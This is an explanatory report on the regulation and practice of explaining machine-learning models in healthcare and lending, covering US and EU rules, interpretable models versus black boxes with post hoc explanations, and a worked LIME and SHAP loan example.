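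The same program remains a device if it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance. A score that predicts infection within the next day would probably remain a device too. One reason is that a clinician who has to act at once may have no time to review anything. FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion, together with how far the software automates the decision. But under another passage in the guidance, time-critical software still fails the third criterion, which the National Law Review suggests may be an oversight. Covington adds that FDA has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, so developers of urgent alerts have to guess whether theirs are covered.

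In June 2024, FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning tools that are medical devices. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends that developers tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and known limitations, including biases and gaps in the data. It also recommends that they communicate the device's logic (how it reaches a result) "when available". A developer who cannot explain a black box can therefore still follow the principles, which are not binding.

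### The disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Another US rule applies to the software that holds patients' records. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

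Since January 2025, developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to disclose 31 facts about it, which ONC calls source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs, and who will maintain and monitor it. The list also covers the use of race, sex and similar characteristics as inputs, and measures of fairness. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

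The rule never required reasons for an individual patient's score. It also set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains, so a developer could comply by disclosing that its tool performed badly. That disclosure still helps buyers who read it, because they can choose another tool. The rule did not cover tools that a hospital built or added itself outside the certified product.

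On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes both the disclosure and the risk management requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditing office. The requirements still apply in early December, but a hospital buying a tool for next year cannot count on them. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC originally proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. ONC removed only 14, but kept its plan to remove the requirements for predictive tools.

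ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the main readers were always hospital committees and safety teams, not clinicians on a night shift. Some of the many public comments opposing the change made the same argument.

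The regulation supports that reply, because ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) required access only for "a limited set of identified users". Some accounts of HTI-5, such as Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), instead describe the old requirement as a display for clinicians at the point of care. Since the rule did not require such a display, low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the disclosures failed. Better evidence would be whether committees used them to reject or restrict tools.

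ONC's argument that other rules cover the risk also has gaps. FDA does not review many of the tools in health records, for the reasons above. The federal nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. From 28 December hospitals will still have that duty, but certification rules will no longer require the developer of a hospital's record software to tell the hospital which inputs a tool uses.

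Hospitals can use contracts in place of the rule. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the 31 facts in the purchase agreement and with every update, to monitor the tool themselves, and to record how often staff override it. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital.

In Medicare's WISeR programme, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and part of their pay comes from the savings on requests they refuse. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If all the AI's approvals stood, the reviewers approved 58% of the requests the AI had not (22 of every 38). This record of overrides shows how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI, but not which of them was right about what patients needed.

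### The European rules

In the European Union, medical AI has to satisfy two sets of rules. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires a manufacturer to validate its software, show through a clinical evaluation that the device performs as intended, and give users instructions that cover its purpose, performance and remaining risks. It does not mention explanations of models.

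The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets that condition. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

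In one sense of "interpret", a doctor can interpret a risk of 80% if she knows that about 80 of every 100 patients with that score developed the infection, even if she does not know why this patient got the score. On that reading, good performance data would be enough. Article 14 comes somewhat closer to requiring explanations. It requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret outputs correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and can stay alert to the danger of relying on the system too much. But it does not require developers to provide an interpretation tool.

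These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal would allow a delay until 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. A hospital negotiating a contract that runs beyond 2027 should check the status of both proposals.

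Patients get less from the EU AI Act than borrowers do. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III. These include sorting emergency patients by urgency, but most medical devices are high-risk under a different provision, so Article 86 does not cover them. The GDPR is unlikely to help patients either, because a doctor who examines them and weighs other evidence usually relies less on the model than the lender in the SCHUFA case did.

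### No rule requires proof that an explanation is faithful

The rules differ in how far they concern the model as a whole and how far they concern one patient.

| Rule | Information about data and performance | Reasons for one output |
|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria for software that is not a device | Recommended in guidance | The clinician must be able to review the basis |
| Transparency principles for machine learning devices | Recommended | Recommended when available |
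| US certification rule, until 28 December 2026 | Required, with no minimum performance | Not required |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest | Required | Output must be interpretable; explanation only where applicable |

None of them expressly requires a developer to prove that an explanation matches what the model does. The FDA criteria arguably imply this requirement. If software displays reasons that played no part in its recommendation, the clinician is not reviewing the basis for that recommendation, and the developer should not benefit from the exemption. But a developer can decide for itself that its software qualifies, so the FDA may never see the explanation or any test of it.

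Annex IV of the AI Act requires the developer's technical documentation to include an assessment of the measures that help users interpret outputs. An assessor could reasonably expect this to include evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, but the Act does not mention faithfulness or set a test for it. A developer might instead submit a survey in which doctors found the explanations clear, even though doctors can find a wrong explanation clear.

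The gap matters most for software that avoids device review because a clinician can supposedly check it. If its explanations do not reflect how the model reached its output, the clinician's check is not a working substitute for the regulator's review, and the clinician cannot tell this from the screen. A hospital can close part of the gap by asking the developer how it tested the explanations against the model, on which patients, and how often they failed.

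## Choosing between an interpretable model, an added explanation and validation alone

A bank or hospital can use an interpretable model, which people can read directly, so there is no need to check whether a separate explanation matches the model. It can instead use a black box and add a post hoc explanation, or rely on validation alone, which means testing the model against real outcomes without giving reasons for individual outputs. Each option has serious defenders. The bank or hospital has to choose early because the choice limits which models a developer can build.

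### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Like Afroogh and colleagues, she argues that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant does not know which group she is in.

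A stand-in can also give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. It also seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way than ProPublica's simple model could reproduce. (ProPublica also compared the score's errors by race, and that comparison needs no stand-in.)

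A model's complexity can itself cause mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 27% of forms (0.99^130) will have no errors. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

In return for all this, COMPAS seems to offer no extra accuracy. In data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

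share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* sets the price of an extra rule. At *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Anyone can see that the resulting model treats young men differently from young women, and can object.

Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy requires a black box, at least when the data are tables of meaningful facts. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team improved performance much more by reading the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them.

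She suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the ban to make the organisation prove that no similarly accurate interpretable model exists. Nobody can search every possible model, so that version would come close to a complete ban. The reporting duty is more practical, and a hospital or bank can already demand the same comparison from a supplier.

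Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computing and more knowledge of the subject to build, and that many organisations have no one with the training. She also notes that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their income if the model were simple enough to copy. But she argues that, in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

### How a readable model exposed the asthma error

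In the mid-1990s, a US research project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks, which are black boxes, made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

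Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This pattern was real in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would deny these patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

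The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers therefore gave up some accuracy and chose logistic regression. That model had the asthma error too, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

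Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*ₖ(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of death. Adding one point to the log-odds raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. Each *f* can be drawn as a curve or a small coloured grid that a doctor can look at.

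The model had 56 such terms, and the one for asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could remove that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended investigating before anyone used the model.

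### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The additive model was also the most accurate of the five that Caruana and colleagues compared on the pneumonia data. In other comparisons on tabular data, using an interpretable model lowered AUC by anywhere from almost nothing to several points, depending on the data and on which interpretable model the researchers tried.

| Data | Interpretable model | Black box |
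|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive model 0.858 | Boosted trees 0.849 |
| Readmission to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive model 0.7833 | Boosted trees 0.7835 |
| 24 real datasets, including health and credit (Krishnamoorthy) | Additive model 0.908; rule model 0.900 | Boosted trees 0.909 |
| Six loan datasets (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression 0.716 | Boosted trees 0.770; foundation model 0.783 |

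Boosted trees, the usual black box for this kind of data, add up hundreds of small decision trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared models on 24 datasets, and boosted trees were barely ahead of a modern additive model. But the additive model had an average of 2,278 separate values to inspect, not far below the 3,051 end points of the boosted trees. A much shorter rule model, with 133 parts, lost about one point of AUC. These parts are not equally hard to read, since a graph can show many of the additive model's values as one curve. Even so, a bank that wants a model short enough to print on a page should expect to lose more accuracy than one content with a set of graphs.

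Choosing an interpretable model seems to sacrifice more accuracy in credit. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a foundation model, came first with an average AUC of 0.764, just ahead of the best boosted trees at 0.750. Foundation models of this kind are large neural networks trained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, and they need no fitting to the bank's own data. In a further experiment on six of the datasets, logistic regression correctly ranked 716 of every 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, while the boosted trees correctly ranked 770. With a gap that size, a lender loses more money and refuses more people who would have repaid.

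Logistic regression is a weak test of what interpretable models can do, though. It gives each input one weight, so it cannot represent a risk that falls and then rises with age unless someone adds that shape by hand. On the pneumonia data, the additive model beat logistic regression by more than a point of AUC and was still readable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of many models gained 3 to 5 points. It also describes a compromise that adds useful yes-or-no conditions from decision trees to a logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues themselves note that interpretable methods designed for credit often lose little accuracy.

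AUC also measures only ranking, while a bank that approves loans above a cut-off needs accurate probabilities. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. A bank can correct this by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match observed results.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three foundation models with a logistic regression designed for rare events, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. Each foundation model came as close to the true risks as the regression did, within a margin set beforehand, in 40 to 44 of the 48 main scenarios. The foundation models were clearly better in only a few scenarios, all with 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of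 them. In a second test with 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, they were clearly better in 25% to 38% and clearly worse in none. A hospital with few records of a rare outcome therefore has some reason to try a foundation model.

No interpretable method is reliably the best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven of them on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They found no stable ranking and no way to predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best. They also cite Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability. A developer who tries one interpretable model, finds that it performs worse than a black box and switches has therefore not shown that interpretability caused the difference.

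### How interpretable models mislead

Doctors spotted the asthma error because it contradicted what they knew about the disease, but such contradictions are not a reliable test of a model. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients from a population in which older people are more likely to have kidney disease. They trained a model on 20,000 of these patients and tested it on 100,000 more. The model predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80 and accurate probabilities, yet it associated greater age with lower risk.

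The pattern arose because the data covered only people in hospital. Old people are admitted for many reasons, while a young person in hospital is more likely to be there because of kidney problems. The pattern was correct for the patients the model would be used for, though not for the general population, so a doctor who "repaired" it would have made the predictions worse. The same model gave the most weight to insulin, which did not cause kidney disease in the simulation, and the least to smoking, which did. Carriero and colleagues used a black-box model and a feature attribution, but they stress that interpretable models have the same problem.

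Reading a model therefore reveals odd patterns but does not show which of them are faults. Asking whether the decision would change the conditions that produced a pattern can help identify the faults. Sending asthma patients home would remove the care that kept them alive, so that pattern is dangerous. Using the kidney model in a similar hospital would not change who gets admitted, so its age pattern can stay. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes a similar point about the pneumonia model. He considers it good for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

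The repair is partly guesswork, because the records contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to show how high the new curve should be. Caruana and colleagues also warn that the curves shift when the model is retrained with an input added or removed, because related inputs take over some of its effect. Deleting asthma before retraining could therefore move part of the error into another term, such as wheezing.

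A large interpretable model is also hard to read in full. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and its developers showed the six most important ones for each of three patients. That is enough to discuss a patient, but a harmful term that affects a small group could go unread for years. A reader may also see a proxy for race in an interpretable model and find nothing wrong with it, so these models need outcome tests by group as much as black boxes do.

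### The case for validation alone

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that an explanation of how a model reached its output is no reason to believe the output. They see little hope of checking individual predictions with current explanation methods, so they prefer thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve safety and trust.

Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). A post hoc method fits a plausible explanation to outputs that the black box has already produced. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), Babic and colleagues call the result "fool's gold" because it gives doctors only the appearance of understanding. One experiment supports this worry, since it produced reassuring saliency maps even for completely untrained networks. If the explanation adds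 no real understanding, it cannot make the tool safer, and it may make doctors less careful. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask how well a tool performs when its intended users work with it, and require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier tools.

Medicine has long accepted treatments that work before anyone could explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because patients who took it felt better. Those who favor validation alone argue that a hospital should judge a black-box model the same way, by what happens to patients when doctors use it.

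The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard. A drug trial measures the effect of using the drug by giving it to some patients and withholding it from similar ones. Validation of a model often only compares its predictions with past records, and the pneumonia model would have passed that test. Caruana points out that the test records contain the same pattern as the training records, so a model scores higher for predicting that asthma patients are safe.

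A trial in which doctors followed the model could have exposed the error, but only by sending home enough asthma patients for the extra deaths to stand out from the overall result. Rare harms from drugs can go unnoticed in the same way. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Validation can find an unsuspected fault if it affects many people, but a fault confined to a small group usually goes unnoticed until someone thinks to examine that group.

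Some faults also show up only in validation. On four sets of real patient data, Ebrahim found that no model, including logistic regression, handled differences between populations in how common the outcome was. A doctor reading the regression would see sensible weights and no sign that its predicted risks were all too high for her hospital. Recalibration on 500 local patients largely solved the problem. In simulations with models built on 500 patients, recalibrating on only 100 local ones made the predictions worse, so a small clinic may need to pool its records with others before recalibrating.

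### The case for an approximate explanation

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations do not reproduce a black box's computation, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts often cannot describe how they reached a judgement either, yet their colleagues rely on the reasons they give. Scientists likewise learn from simplified models that are false in detail. Hatherley and colleagues think a doctor needs a working sense of how the tool behaves, such as how its output would change if a test result were different. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved people's ability to predict such changes.

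They also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues of radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw highlighted regions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the black-box model's output. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This is direct evidence against the claim that explanations can only mislead, but it comes from one task in which the experts could check the highlighted regions by eye.

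Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations but concede that an explanation does not justify an output by itself, cannot reliably reveal that a model depends on a spurious pattern, and can increase over-reliance. They want doctors also to be told who built the tool, what data it was trained on and where it fails. They also suggest requiring doctors to record their own judgement or wait 30 seconds before seeing the model's advice. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley concludes that post hoc methods cannot currently overcome the opacity of medical AI. The two positions are compatible, because a method can help with some tasks without making a black box understandable.

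The comparison with human experts works less well when the person who receives the reason has to act on it. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when his real worry is his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but anyone who then finds the money will be turned down again. A refused borrower is in the same position if the bank's explanation names her debts but the decision depended on her job. Unlike a radiologist, who can check an approximate explanation against the image, the borrower has nothing to check hers against.

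Knowing the limits of an approximate explanation helps only if they concern the case at hand. Suppose a lender explains its model's decisions using a simpler model that approximates it. A borrower learns more from how closely the two models agree on applicants similar to her than from their overall agreement rate.

An approximate explanation is most useful for suggesting possible faults to investigate. In the kidney simulation, the feature attribution clearly showed the strange effect of age in a black box, so a similar plot would probably have exposed the asthma pattern in the 1990s neural networks. Rudin concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed that a network was reading the word "portable" on X-ray images, a label for the type of machine. Someone who suspects a fault can test for it by changing the relevant input and running the model again, so a mistaken suspicion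 wastes only a little time. But a plot without surprises is not evidence that the model has no hidden faults, and a committee that treats such a plot as grounds for approval gets false assurance.

### When to choose which

For loan decisions based on tabular financial data, lenders should start with an interpretable model. A US lender cannot rely on validation alone, because Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the *CK* judgment has a similar effect on fully automated decisions in the EU. The lender can read those reasons directly from an interpretable model. It should switch to a black box only if the black box outperforms several well-built interpretable models on the lender's own records, by enough to outweigh the risk of giving applicants wrong reasons. A lender that switches also has to test whether the explanations are faithful to the black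 box.

For patient risk scores built from similar tables, an interpretable model validated on local patients is usually the better choice too. The case for one is strongest where treatment has affected the recorded outcomes, as with asthma, because testing on past records cannot reveal the resulting errors. It is also strong when a developer wants to avoid FDA review on the ground that clinicians can check the basis for each recommendation.

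A short list of rules is rarely an option for medical images, although Rudin reports that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The decision to trust an image model then has to depend mostly on validation, ideally in a trial that measures patient outcomes. Highlighted regions are worth adding if doctors who see them make better decisions than doctors who do not.

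The case for an interpretable model depends more on how soon mistakes come to light than on how high the stakes are. High stakes make both hidden errors and lost accuracy more harmful, so they do not automatically favour an interpretable model. A hospital that rejected a much better tumour detector because nobody could interpret it would harm patients. If a model predicts which patients will miss an appointment, the clinic learns within days whether the predictions were right and can rely on validation. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has the least data on the people it may have wronged and more reason to want an interpretable model.

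An organisation that needs a large language model (LLM) to read free text can still use an interpretable model to make the decision. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose an interpretable model, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". That is true of reading a letter from an employer, but a bank can use an LLM to extract the applicant's income and length of employment, then pass those facts to an interpretable model that scores the loan application. Leonelli proposes a similar division for welfare claims, in which the LLM reads the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities that link them, does the reasoning. This design has not yet been trialled. An interpretable model would also treat a misread salary as correct, so the bank would have to check the extracted facts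 against the documents and let applicants see them.

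## Reading a feature attribution: a worked loan example

A lender that chooses a black box usually takes its reasons for each decision from LIME or SHAP. Software normally draws either method's feature attribution as a bar chart, which does not show the choices that went into it. The effect of those choices is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. This invented one adds up three facts about an applicant:

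score = 20 + 30 × steady income + 25 × clean repayment + 20 × district

Each input is 1 if the applicant has the favourable value and 0 if not. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 60. Applicants belong to two groups of equal size, X and Y, and the model does not take group as an input. In both groups, 60% of people have a steady income and 50% have a clean repayment record, independently of each other and of district. But 80% of group X live in the favoured district, compared with 20% of group Y.

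The bank refuses an applicant from group Y who has a steady income, a poor repayment record and a home outside the favoured district. Her score is 20 + 30 = 50, and she asks why she was refused.

### How LIME would answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It chooses its simple stand-in model *g* to make this total as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + penalty for complexity

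The sum runs over LIME's altered copies *z* of the applicant's record. The black box's output for a copy is *f*(*z*), and *π*(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the applicant:

*π*(*z*) = exp(−*d*²/*σ*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the copy and her record, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. Whoever runs LIME chooses *σ*, the distance measure, how to alter the record and how many inputs to keep in the explanation.

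Suppose that the inputs to *g* record which of her three values each copy keeps, and that there is no penalty. Taking away her steady income always lowers the score by 30 points, so LIME assigns +30 to income. Giving her a clean record always raises the score by 25 points, so her poor record gets −25. Her district gets −20 for the same reason. The fit is perfect because the model is already a weighted sum. A real black box may curve sharply even close to the applicant, and then no weighted sum describes it well.

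### How SHAP would answer

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average output and accounts for the gap between it and this applicant's output. Imagine someone who knows nothing about her and then learns her inputs one at a time, in random order. Each new fact moves the score that this person should expect. An input's Shapley value is the average size of its move over all possible orders:

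*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

- *φᵢ* is the contribution of input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs.
- *S* is a set of other inputs, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |*S*| is the number of inputs in it.
- *v*(*S*) is the expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in *S*, and *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) is the expected output once that person also knows input *i*.
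- *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*, and 0! is 1.

The first bracket is the probability that the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i* in a random order. With three inputs, this probability is 1/3 when *i* comes first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can come second, and 1/3 when it comes last.

The formula becomes much simpler for an additive model, *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*, whose inputs are independent. Before anyone learns input *i*, it adds its weight times its average, *wᵢμᵢ*, to the expected output. Afterwards it adds *wᵢxᵢ*. Because the inputs are independent, learning *i* does not change what to expect of the others, so the second bracket is *wᵢxᵢ* − *wᵢμᵢ* for every set *S*. The probabilities in the first bracket add up to 1, which leaves

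*φᵢ* = *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*)

or weight times (value minus average).

### The refused applicant's chart

Since the groups are equal in size, half of all applicants live in the favoured district. The average score is therefore

20 + 30 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 60.5

and the applicant's three contributions are:

- steady income: 30 × (1 − 0.6) = +12
- repayment: 25 × (0 − 0.5) = −12.5
- district: 20 × (0 − 0.5) = −10

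They account for her whole score, because 60.5 + 12 − 12.5 − 10 = 50. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the constant *b*, here 20, as the starting point for a linear model. That is a slip, since the contributions add up to her score only from the average.)

Her repayment record is the main reason for the refusal. LIME ranks income first by size and SHAP ranks repayment first, and both rankings are correct. LIME compares her steady income with an unsteady one, a difference of 30 points. SHAP compares it with the average applicant's income, and because most applicants have a steady income, hers puts her only 12 points ahead.

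Yet she would score 70 and get the loan if she lived in the favoured district, or score 75 and get it if she instead had a clean repayment record. The bank approves anyone with at least two of the three favourable values, so her district was just as decisive as her repayment record.

SHAP shows this if the bank applies it to the decision instead of the score. Across all applicants, the chance of approval is 55%. Learning the applicant's district lowers her expected chance by a different amount depending on what is already known:

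| Already known | Chance before | Chance after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 30% | 1/3 |
| Steady income | 75% | 50% | 1/6 |
| Poor repayment | 30% | 0% | 1/6 |
| Both | 50% | 0% | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the four drops is 34.2 percentage points. The same calculation also gives 34.2 points for repayment, while steady income adds 13.3. Repayment is therefore the leading reason for her score, but it ties with district as a reason for the decision.

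### Adding a group that the model ignores

The chart has no bar for group because the model has no such input. An auditor might add group as a fourth input with a weight of zero to see whether SHAP gives it a nonzero attribution. The answer depends on how SHAP fills in the inputs it treats as unknown, and there are two standard ways to do this.

The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs as if they were unrelated to the known ones. District then stays at −10, and group contributes 0 because changing it never changes the score.

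The conditional version respects the correlations in the data. Someone who learns only that the applicant belongs to group Y should expect her to earn 20 × 0.2 = 4 points for district, not the overall average of 10. Group has therefore already taken part of the blame before anyone looks at her address:

| Order | Group | District |
|---|---|---|
| Group first | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| District first | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
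| Average | −3 | −7 |

Income and repayment keep their values, because they are independent of both group and district.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions. For each ranking, they then set the top inputs to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so an applicant who wants to know what to change should prefer it. However, the test favors that version, because in a linear model the interventional ranking puts first the input that would move the output most when set to its average.

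Some researchers suggest using the conditional version of Shapley values to detect bias, since it can reveal that a model depends on an excluded trait through other inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that this version can mislead a fairness review, because readers may conclude that the model uses the trait directly. In their example, a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten inputs, but the conditional version gave some credit to all seven unused inputs.

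The loan example supports both points. The −3 is a correct sign that district is a proxy for group, but it does not measure how much the model disadvantages group Y. If everyone in X and nobody in Y lived in the favoured district, district and group would be interchangeable, and the conditional version would still split the contribution evenly, at −5 each. A nonzero value does not prove bias either. If people in Y were less likely to have steady incomes, the conditional version would also assign group part of income's contribution, even though a bank has good reason to consider income.

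More strangely, the conditional version gives a different explanation to an applicant from group X with exactly the same record. Knowing her group raises the expected points for district from 10 to 16, so group gets +3 and district −13. Her leading reason is now district, while the applicant from Y is told about repayment, even though the model scores the two women identically.

A proxy can also hide an ordinary credit factor. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) analysed a black-box model built on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. An earlier default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, apparently because the model relied on a loan grade that already reflected the applicant's credit history. A list of reasons that left out the default would be accurate about the model, but it would mislead an applicant whose default had lowered her grade.

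Even when a protected characteristic is an input, the size of its bar depends on how the developer codes it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) studied models that predict income and public health insurance, and found that changing the categories used for a characteristic changed the importance SHAP gave it. A small bar for age may therefore reflect the choice of age bands.

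### Choosing the comparison group

So far we have compared the applicant with the average of all applicants, but a bank can choose any comparison group. If it compares her only with others in group Y, the average score is 20 + 18 + 12.5 + 4 = 54.5. Her district then contributes 20 × (0 − 0.2) = −4. The district looks unimportant because most people in her group share the same disadvantage.

The bank could also compare her with applicants who narrowly passed. Those who scored 65 or 70 all live in the favoured district. Of these, 60% have a steady income and 40% have a clean repayment record. Their average score is 20 + 18 + 10 + 20 = 68.

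| Compared with | Average score | Income | Repayment | District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60.5 | +12 | −12.5 | −10 |
| Group Y | 54.5 | +12 | −12.5 | −4 |
| Group X | 66.5 | +12 | −12.5 | −16 |
| Applicants who scored 65 or 70 | 68 | +12 | −10 | −20 |

Each row adds up to 50. Repayment is the leading reason in the first two rows, and district is the leading reason in the last two. Regulation B would allow her refusal notice to list either one first.

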